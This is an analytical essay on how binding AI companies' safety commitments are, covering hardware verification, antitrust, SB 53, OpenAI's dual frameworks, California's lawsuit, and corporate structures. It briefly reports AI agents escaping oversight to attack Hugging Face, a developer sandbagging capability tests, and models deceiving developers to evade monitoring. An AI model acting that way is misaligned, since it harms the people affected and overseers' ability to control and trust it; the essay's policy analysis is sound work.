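*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building verification into the hardware. A sealed enclosure would hold an AI chip and a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. The second processor could certify that a model had used less than a certain amount of computing power without revealing anything else about the model. It could also enforce rules, for example by stopping a training run at an agreed limit. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase the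 secret key it uses to sign its certificates and could also destroy the chip.

Petrie and colleagues had states mainly in mind, but companies could use the same devices to bind themselves to one another. How binding the result would be depends on who can change the rules, whether that is the chip's owner, a group of governments acting together, or someone in between. An owner who can change the rules alone is not bound by them. If nobody could change them, a mistaken rule would last as long as the chips, so the proposal includes regular updates, perhaps every three months, and a chip that missed one would stop working. Nobody has yet built a version that could withstand a determined state. A developer that trained its model to do badly on capability tests would be a problem even if the device were perfect.

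### When an agreement to pause is illegal

Antitrust law might prevent AI companies from agreeing to a joint pause, even if they trusted one another. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements to limit output. Felstead argues that a court might see a joint pause as an agreement to limit output, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop or sell products.

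A safety motive may not protect the companies from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about AI, where the harm could be catastrophic and fall on people who never dealt with the companies. But a company that lost could owe three times the damage it had caused, and its lawyers may be unwilling to take that risk.

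The legal risk depends on how a pause is arranged. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which, when one model fails a safety test, other developers pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal contract among the companies carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between, because one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. The features that would make a pause credible, such as the duty to notify and the penalty for defecting, are also the best evidence that the companies made an illegal agreement.

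US antitrust authorities could reduce the uncertainty by publishing guidance, and they have opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors. Congress could also explicitly protect safety cooperation, perhaps modeled on an existing exemption for sharing cybersecurity information, as Lawfare has suggested. The simplest solution would be a law requiring every frontier developer to stop at a given threshold, since companies that stop because the law requires it are not colluding. A company can reasonably cite antitrust law for not signing a pact with rivals, but it is a weak reason for refusing to give an outside reviewer a veto, since the company would be binding only itself.

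### What Amodei and OpenAI have bound themselves to

Amodei's September essay proposed that the whole industry slow down. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable group of agents behaving like those in the Hugging Face attack could do enormous damage. His plan had three steps: evaluators working inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. He committed Anthropic only to the first. The other two depended on rivals and governments, so the essay put no limit on Anthropic's own pace.

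On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling for a law while still rejecting a full pause. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that government agencies or licensed testers would examine frontier models, and regulators could block their training, internal use or release. A developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next ones, except for safety work.

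Anthropic's own measures are milder. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. According to Diario TI, Amodei presented the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 roughly indicates how much longer he would wait if his rivals had to wait too.

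Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had already mentioned its training delay in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October. News reports such as *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) nevertheless presented the delay as a revelation. Its mention in the prospectus makes the delay more believable, because a false statement there can bring legal trouble. But Anthropic alone decides when the work that justified the delay is finished and which research counts as safety work under the 14-day rule.

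Amodei also promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei does not explain how the company would find this out. Because the promise depends on Anthropic's own beliefs, it would be very hard for anyone else to enforce.

Some critics see the whole plan as self-serving. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argued in October that coordinated pacing would protect established companies from newcomers. An industry leader could profit from a slowdown that applied to everyone, so its support for one is weak evidence of caution. The November proposal answers part of this criticism because it would apply only to frontier companies, leave American states free to pass stricter laws, and give companies that comply no protection from lawsuits.

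OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company argue for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. To set the thresholds, OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text, alongside other tests. The first threshold would concern whether people can still monitor what models do.

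Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would verify compliance or what would happen to a developer that exceeded it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control, but it kept the right to judge whether building a particular system would do so.

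OpenAI's only concrete commitment was to publish its perplexity figures over time, despite their value to competitors, according to The Free Press Journal. Outsiders can see whether OpenAI publishes the figures but can't verify them, because OpenAI calculates them with its own internal code.

The two proposals differ most in who would set the rules. OpenAI wants developers to agree on standards among themselves, which could conflict with antitrust law if the standards limited what each could build. Amodei wants a law, which would avoid that problem and bind companies that never agreed to it. Until Congress passes one, Anthropic can drop the 14-day wait at any time.

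## Laws that hold a company to its own safety policy

A developer that breaks a voluntary pledge usually faces little more than criticism. But since January 2026, California has been able to fine the largest developers for breaking their own safety frameworks. Its law, SB 53, leaves each company to write its own framework and requires the company to follow it.

### What SB 53 requires

The main duties fall on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and that had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting their affiliates. Under the law, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must:

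1. Publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using its models internally.
2. "Implement" and "comply with" that framework.
3. Publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part.
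4. Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses.
5. Report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days.
6. Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework.

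The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. It sets no minimum level of safety. For instance, a company must describe how it uses outside assessors, but it could apparently meet this duty by saying that it uses them when it sees fit.

The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. An analysis by the California Legislature shows that late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million. They also made the assessments of internal use confidential and exempted misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

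The largest fine for one violation, $1 million, is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company these duties cover. After its agents' break-ins, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on computing power to review what its agents had done, according to Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026), so the fine would pay for less than two days of that review. A court could find several violations, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework.

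A company can also rewrite its framework without anyone's consent. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Apparently, it could loosen a rule, release a model that the old rule would have stopped, and publish and justify the change three weeks later. Anthropic's 2023 policy was stricter on this point, because the policy document had to reflect any change before the change took effect.

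### New York, the European Union and the Federal Trade Commission

Like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. But it gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law that would codify the California and New York laws and a similar one from Illinois, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Congress could extend these duties to the whole country or replace them with weaker ones, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

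The European Union has more control over what companies promise. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable models, and a developer can show that it meets them by signing a Code of Practice. As Stelling and colleagues explain, signatories must give the EU's AI Office a risk management framework that meets specified criteria. A company that declines to sign the code is still subject to the act. The act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU can restrict a model.

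The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies on a much older law against unfair or deceptive business practices. This law doesn't require anyone to publish a safety policy, but a company that publishes one and ignores it may have deceived its customers. The FTC has applied this reasoning to companies that broke their own privacy policies. It generally can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order against the company and seek penalties if the company violates that order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating such an order.

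To prove deception, the FTC must show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices. This is easier to show for a claim about how a chatbot handles personal data than for a promise to stop developing an unreleased model, since few customers choose a chatbot because of such a promise. Infobae reported that an FTC official has confirmed an industry-wide investigation of AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI.

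### OpenAI's two frameworks

A company that must follow its own framework can protect itself by promising less in it. It can also write two frameworks and designate the less demanding one as the framework the law requires. Critics accuse OpenAI of doing this.

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework* in 2023 and revised it in April 2025. In May 2026 it added a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designated as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework the EU code requires it to have. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's corporate restructuring, calls the new framework a "watered-down version" of the old one. The table compares the new framework with the *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

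| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Critical capability | OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards | OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but does not promise to halt development |
| Third-party testing | OpenAI will work with outside evaluators in some circumstances | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts |
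| Internal use | Safeguards apply to some internal uses, and at the Critical level to development itself | Covers released models, and internal ones only "in some cases" |
| Size of the harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control | No separate category with its own thresholds | A separate category with three tiers, most of them exploratory |

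The most important difference is that the new framework leaves out the promise to halt. OpenAI kept the threshold for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where the top tier repeats the old definition of Critical capability almost word for word. Under the new framework, a model "may be approved for continued development" if its remaining risk is acceptable, which suggests that OpenAI could withhold approval, but OpenAI doesn't commit to doing so.

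The change on outside testing is smaller than it looks, because the older promise already depended on OpenAI deciding that a release warranted deeper testing and on suitable evaluators being available. The new framework also covers much smaller harms, as well as loss of control and harmful manipulation. "Watered-down" fairly describes OpenAI's promises about the most dangerous models, but not the whole document.

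When OpenAI (2026) published the new framework, it said that the Preparedness Framework remains "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law, and that the new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties. This is a reasonable way to organise compliance work, but it also lets OpenAI present the stronger document to the public as its policy while risking fines mainly for breaking the weaker one.

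This difference soon mattered in the case of OpenAI's Astra model. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI also said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. By early September it had confirmed the Critical rating, restarted its largest training run and announced that it would release Astra soon. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI did all this before updating the framework to set out the safeguards a Critical model needs.

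On a strict reading, the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified those safeguards. OpenAI could argue that it specified them when it tightened its security in August. Either way, the attorney general would struggle to fine OpenAI under SB 53 for failing to halt, because OpenAI left the promise to halt out of the framework it designated under the law.

SB 53 still gives the Preparedness Framework some legal force, because it prohibits developers from making misleading statements anywhere about how they manage catastrophic risk. If OpenAI told the public that it followed the Preparedness Framework while knowingly ignoring it, the attorney general could sue over the statement. A lawyer could also argue that both documents count as OpenAI's framework, since the company wrote that they "together describe" its practices. But this argument is harder to win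 because OpenAI explicitly chose one document.

### Exceptions for what rivals do

A framework can also allow a company to relax its safeguards because a competitor has done so. Fortune (2025) reported that, under its April 2025 revision, OpenAI would consider releasing even a Critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above medium risk. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and satisfy itself that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Anthropic's 2024 policy contained a similar exception.

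Stelling and colleagues found that several of the 12 companies they studied measure risk relative to competitors, and warn that this could weaken standards across the industry. Suppose one developer releases a model without a certain safeguard. A second developer drops the same safeguard, reasoning that its own model adds little risk, and a third cites both examples and does the same. The second and third developers may both be right about their own models, but people who want to misuse AI can now choose from three models without the safeguard, and no developer has a reason to be the first to restore it.

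SB 53 doesn't prevent this, because a company that relaxes its safeguards under such a clause is still following its framework. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has no explicit exception based on what rivals do, but OpenAI decides for itself what level of risk is acceptable.

### The Midas Project's allegations

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, first accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 in February 2026, before the Frontier Governance Framework existed. The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had treated as having High cyber capability. OpenAI had promised to put safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) in place before large-scale internal use of models at that level. The Midas Project alleged that it had not done so. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work autonomously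 for long periods, and that it did not believe this model could.

The wording of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives each side some support. The list of required safeguards contains no condition about autonomy, but the description of the risk beside it mentions long-range autonomy. The reading without the condition seems more natural. OpenAI wrote the rule, and a company that can face penalties for breaking its own rules has a reason to prefer the narrower reading, which includes the condition.

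In September the Midas Project made a second set of allegations, this time about the new framework. They covered a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, and GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had committed to assessing models in four categories and assigning each a risk tier. The company's published safety reports on these models gave no tiers and had no sections for the four categories. OpenAI had instead published assessments under the Preparedness Framework, which, according to the Midas Project, do not cover loss of control. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," said Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, adding that the company then has to follow them.

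OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shared its findings through its safety reports and frameworks. It repeated that the Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach, but did not explain why the tiers were missing.

The complaint about tiers alone is the weaker part of the allegation, because OpenAI promised to estimate risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and described most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. The complaint about loss of control is stronger. OpenAI wrote that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and SB 53 requires a developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a model. Under the law, a risk can be catastrophic if it involves a model evading its developer's control. If OpenAI made such an assessment, it should have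 published a summary, and if it didn't make one, it appears to have broken its framework. OpenAI could still argue that its other tests covered the same danger under another name.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI, but over the July break-in at Hugging Face. In August a coalition of state attorneys general warned OpenAI that it might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to City & State Pennsylvania (2026). Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month. His suit, filed on 16 November, alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

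Bonta reportedly alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Both claims are based on laws that predate SB 53. Reports of the suit by the Los Angeles Times, the Associated Press, AFP and Engadget do not mention a claim under SB 53 itself.

SB 53 may not have suited the Hugging Face attack well. Most of its definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody has reported any of these from the attack. One definition does cover a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception. The Frontier Governance Framework applies to internal models only in some cases, and the attack came from an internal test.

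The older laws also give the state remedies that SB 53's penalty section lacks. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits it made from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that he is also seeking $2,500 per violation, and that the changes would include monitoring systems and secure testing environments. An order restricting how a frontier company tests its models could cost it far more than a $1 million fine.

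The suit also concerns OpenAI's public assurances about safety and security, which Bonta calls deceptive, the Associated Press reports. His office alleges, for example, that OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). If a court accepts this claim, companies could be liable for safety promises that they never put in a legally required framework.

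OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. No court has yet tested the allegations. According to The Vanguard USA, the complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mostly with public material, blog posts and redacted messages. If a state attorney general with subpoena power can't get detailed records, other outsiders have little chance of proving that a company broke its framework.

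### Whether enforceable promises shrink

Karnofsky's argument for treating safety frameworks like new software implies that legal enforcement could make companies write vaguer promises. OpenAI's two frameworks fit this prediction, since the promise to halt appears only in the one it did not designate under SB 53. Anthropic also separated the two kinds of promise in December 2025, when it published a compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document.

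But companies wrote vague promises well before SB 53 took effect. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. Some had weakened their commitments over time without clearly explaining why. The researchers scored only what companies had written down, so a careful company with a brief framework could score badly. Still, the results show that companies did not make precise promises even when they faced no legal penalties.

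California's fines are also probably too small to make a company promise less. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of breaking a promise in a given year, and the attorney general would win a $1 million fine in half of those cases. The expected cost is only $50,000 a year. The company's lawyers may worry more about European fines or about the litigation itself, which could force the company to hand over internal documents. The Frontier Governance Framework serves both California and the EU, so it had to account for the larger European penalties as well.

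Lawmakers could require certain promises, as the EU code partly does, or make every published safety commitment enforceable. The second option would close the gap between OpenAI's two documents, but OpenAI might respond by deleting the stronger promises or no longer publishing them, which would deprive outsiders of useful information. For example, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools, and that a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage of development or deployment. Both practices go beyond what it promised in the Frontier Governance Framework.

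OpenAI could add those practices to the Frontier Governance Framework at any time. This would be a stronger signal than a blog post, because the attorney general could sue if OpenAI stopped following them while they were still in the framework. OpenAI could later remove them, but it would have to publish the change and justify it within 30 days.

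## Charters, trusts and agreements with state attorneys general

A developer's management can usually loosen a safety framework with the board's approval. Changing the company's legal form is harder. Shareholders normally have to vote before a company can amend its certificate of incorporation, which creates the company and states its purpose. A charity that abandons its mission may have to answer to a state official. OpenAI and Anthropic have both built safety commitments into their legal structures, but few people have the right to enforce them.

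### Public benefit corporations

OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs) under Delaware law. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company ultimately work for its shareholders, but directors of a PBC must balance the shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company materially affects and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. The statute does not specify how much weight each should get. Courts accept the directors' balance if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not choose something that nobody of ordinary, sound judgment would approve.

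If the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) had to choose between delaying a model by six months for more safety work and releasing it on schedule, a court would probably uphold either decision. The PBC form therefore protects careful directors from impatient shareholders, but it does little to make other directors take more care.

Only shareholders, not the public, can sue to enforce the balance, and in a private company they must together own at least 2% of the shares. At the $852 billion valuation given in CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2% of OpenAI would be worth about $17 billion. Investors with that much money in the company are unlikely to sue over a model released too soon.

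A PBC's stated benefit is also easier to change than it used to be. Delaware once required two-thirds of the shares to approve a change. Since 2020, a proposal by the board and approval by a simple majority of the voting shares have been enough, unless the company's certificate requires more.

### OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware

OpenAI is under stricter rules than an ordinary PBC because two attorneys general insisted on them. It began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later ran its business through a subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled. In December 2024 it proposed to end that control. Both attorneys general supervise charities in their states. Under Delaware law, the attorney general also represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*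 (2025). After the two offices intervened, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control of a new PBC.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, is an agreement between the state and OpenAI's nonprofit. The next day, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a Statement of No Objection, declaring that she would not oppose the restructuring on the condition of OpenAI's commitments. The two documents contain largely the same commitments.

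The most important one requires the PBC's directors, on safety and security issues, to consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI put this rule in the PBC's certificate. On other matters, the directors can still balance the mission against profit.

The nonprofit also holds special shares, called Class N stock, which give it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and the power to remove them. Its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a release. The California memorandum then makes several kinds of change slower or more visible:

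| Change | What the memorandum requires |
|---|---|
| Changing the PBC's mission | The nonprofit's written approval, and 21 days' notice to the attorney general before it consents |
| Transferring control of the PBC | 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents |
| Materially reducing the rights of the Class N shares | 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents |
| Moving either headquarters out of California | 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents |
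| Materially changing the SSC's authority | Advance notice, with no minimum period |
| Ending the memorandum | Written consent of both parties |

The 21-day notice period gives the attorney general time to act, but not a veto. He can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, and the notice does not count as filed until it contains all the material facts. If he still objects, he has to persuade OpenAI or go to court. The parties agreed to take disputes under the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco. They did not set a penalty for a breach, so a judge would have to decide one.

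The memorandum is binding in a way that Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause was not, because OpenAI cannot end it alone. But the other party can release OpenAI from it, which is also the weakness of the bet in Schelling's house-buying example. Attorneys general in both states are elected, and a future one may care more about OpenAI's economic value than its mission. The memorandum's opening paragraphs mention thousands of jobs and over a billion dollars a year of benefit to California.

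OpenAI's acceptance of these terms is weak evidence that it wanted to be bound. It first proposed a structure without them, then agreed to them to avoid a challenge to its restructuring from two state attorneys general. The terms can still restrain OpenAI, whatever its reasons for accepting them.

### How much control the nonprofit has

The nonprofit's power over the PBC depends on directors who mostly sit on both boards. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original proposal, but pointed out that all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the PBC's board. The agreements required that, within a year, a second director serve only the nonprofit. Directors who sit on both boards must attend annual training on their separate duties. A director who approves a decision at the PBC may still find it awkward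 to overrule it at the nonprofit.

Shareholders also have some power over the directors. According to Not For Private Gain, a two-thirds vote can remove a PBC director, although shareholders other than the nonprofit cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The nonprofit held 26% of the common stock after the restructuring. If it voted against a removal, the others would need about 90% of the remaining shares to reach two-thirds, which would be very difficult. The nonprofit would also choose the replacement. Removal would become easier if OpenAI issued many new shares, since the nonprofit's percentage would shrink.

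OpenAI's nonprofit board had even broader legal powers in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, recount that nearly 670 of about 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned and the board resigned. Altman returned within five days, with a new board. The old directors had formal authority, meaning the right to decide, but the employees and Microsoft had much of the real authority, because the employees could move to Microsoft and leave the nonprofit in charge of an almost empty company. The 2025 agreements do not change this division of authority.

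Fan and Nguyen propose a law requiring AI startups to have a safety committee on their boards. Such a law would stop a company from abolishing its committee, but the members could still face the same pressure.

### What the California memorandum leaves open

The mission-only rule applies to "safety and security issues", a term the memorandum does not fully define. The rule covers everything the SSC's members do in that role, and the PBC board's decisions on the same matters. An outsider therefore can't tell how far the rule reaches without knowing what the SSC is entitled to decide.

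According to the memorandum, the SSC oversees safety and security processes for developing and deploying models, and can demand safeguards even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow a release. For further details, the memorandum refers to a written consent that the nonprofit's board adopted in September 2024 and a contract between the nonprofit and the PBC, but neither is attached. OpenAI must give the contract and any material amendments to the attorney general, so at least one outsider can check it. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI in November 2025 to publish the 2024 consent.

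Suppose the PBC's board considers moving computing power from safety research to a new product. If this is a safety issue, the directors must ignore the product's expected profit, but if they treat it as a budget issue, they can weigh that profit against the mission. The directors would normally decide which kind of issue it is, and outsiders might never hear that the question had come up. Not For Private Gain raised a similar concern about lobbying, where the company's commercial interests may conflict with its mission but the rule does not explicitly apply.

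The nonprofit could also give up much of its control by giving up its special shares, a decision the memorandum leaves to the nonprofit's own board. The memorandum does not separately list this among the events that require 21 days' notice. It would probably count as a change of control, and the directors would still owe a duty to the mission, but clearer wording would have removed any doubt about whether notice is required.

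Other promises are too vague to enforce easily. OpenAI agreed, for instance, to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others". Almost any safety programme would satisfy that, so a breach would be much harder to prove than a failure to give 21 days' notice.

The attorney general also kept his other powers when he signed, so California could bring its suit over the Hugging Face break-in without having to show that OpenAI had broken the memorandum.

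### The promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI wanted to avoid a late race in which nobody had time for adequate precautions. It would settle the details case by case, but said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

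The promise addresses competition more directly than most safety frameworks do. A developer that fears falling behind usually speeds up when a rival makes progress, but under the Charter that progress could be a reason to stop if the rival was careful enough.

OpenAI would have to decide whether the rival met that condition, how close it was to AGI, and what counted as AGI. A company in second place has strong commercial reasons to conclude that its rival isn't careful enough. OpenAI can therefore expect to give up much less by making this promise than it first appears, as with a pledge to pause only if every competitor does. It could make the promise more credible by naming an outside panel to judge whether a rival met the condition.

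The attorneys general somewhat strengthened the Charter's standing. OpenAI agreed that the PBC would publish it as the principles for carrying out the mission, and Not For Private Gain quotes a lawyer in Delaware's office who called this "one of the key concessions". But the group points out that the promise to stop and assist would have to be in the PBC's certificate to be legally binding, and OpenAI did not put it there. An attorney general could cite the Charter as evidence of what the mission requires, but it would be far harder to get a judge to order OpenAI to help a competitor.

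### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic relies on its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it described publicly in September 2023, rather than on a nonprofit parent. The trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, that lets its trustees elect and remove some of the company's directors. Under the 2023 plan, the number of directors the trustees could elect would grow over time and as Anthropic raised money, reaching a majority of the board within four years.

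Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, none of whom was to have a financial stake in the company. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so management cannot simply replace one it dislikes. OpenAI's nonprofit can appoint every director of its public benefit corporation, but the two boards have almost the same members. Anthropic's trustees control fewer board seats than OpenAI's nonprofit does, but they are more clearly separate from the company.

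The trustees can influence a model's release only indirectly, by choosing directors, who can question management or replace the chief executive. This process is slow, and the directors they elect still have the duty of any public benefit corporation's directors to balance the mission against shareholders' interests. Anthropic's description of the trust includes no rule like OpenAI's, which requires directors to ignore profit on safety matters.

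A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" and expected the trustees to agree to most amendments. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained more directors. Anthropic's reason was that the arrangement was experimental and might need correcting. That is a fair reason, but the failsafe also lets investors override the trustees if enough investors disagree with them.

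How easy that would be depends on the size of the supermajority and on who holds the voting shares. The 2023 announcement omitted the percentages and the trust agreement, so a reader could not tell whether the founders and a few large investors would be enough. Lawyers who had worked on the trust explained at the time that the company could enforce the agreement, and so could groups of stockholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough. Both have a financial interest in Anthropic.

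The trustees appointed their first director, Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the software company Confluent, in May 2024. A year later they added Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix. These appointments show that the trust used its formal power, but not whether it has ever made Anthropic more cautious. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. It did not need the trust's consent, but directors elected by the trust could have voted against the change. A record of any objections they raised would give outsiders better evidence of the trust's influence than the appointments do.

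### Musk v. Altman

Donors who gave money because of a founding promise may also be able to enforce it. Elon Musk donated about $38 million to OpenAI between 2016 and 2020. He sued in August 2024, arguing that he had given the money on condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source. He claimed that the gifts formed a charitable trust, meaning property that the recipient must use for a particular charitable purpose.

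Musk's right to sue depended on whether such a trust existed (Fortune, 2025). In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called that question a "toss-up" and refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She also noted evidence that Musk had himself considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company.

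The following January she let the case go to trial. OpenAI had argued that a donor could not enforce a charitable trust, but her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw) held that a donor can, alongside the attorney general. She relied partly on a 1964 California Supreme Court decision that ended the attorney general's exclusive right to enforce such trusts, and on a 2005 case about a donor who endowed a medical chair at UCLA. Musk could sue even though he had given through intermediaries. He would still have to prove that he attached conditions to his gifts, because a gift for a charity's general purposes does not create a trust.

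The lawsuit also produced evidence that outsiders could not otherwise have seen. In late 2017, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were assuring Musk that they remained committed to the nonprofit. Brockman wrote in his private notes that he did not want to say they were committed, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". The judge thought the notes could be read as showing intent to deceive, and left the question for trial.

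On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, nine jurors found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. He had three years to bring the claim. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge agreed and dismissed his claims. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, jurors were instructed on the verdict form not to consider whether OpenAI had broken a trust once they had found the claim late, so the trial left that question unresolved.

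Musk said he would appeal. Mondaq reported that by August the court had not ruled on his request for a separate final judgment, which would have let him appeal before the rest of the case ended. In late November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still mentioned only his intention to appeal. The article also covers a separate antitrust suit by Musk's companies, due for trial in Texas in March 2027.

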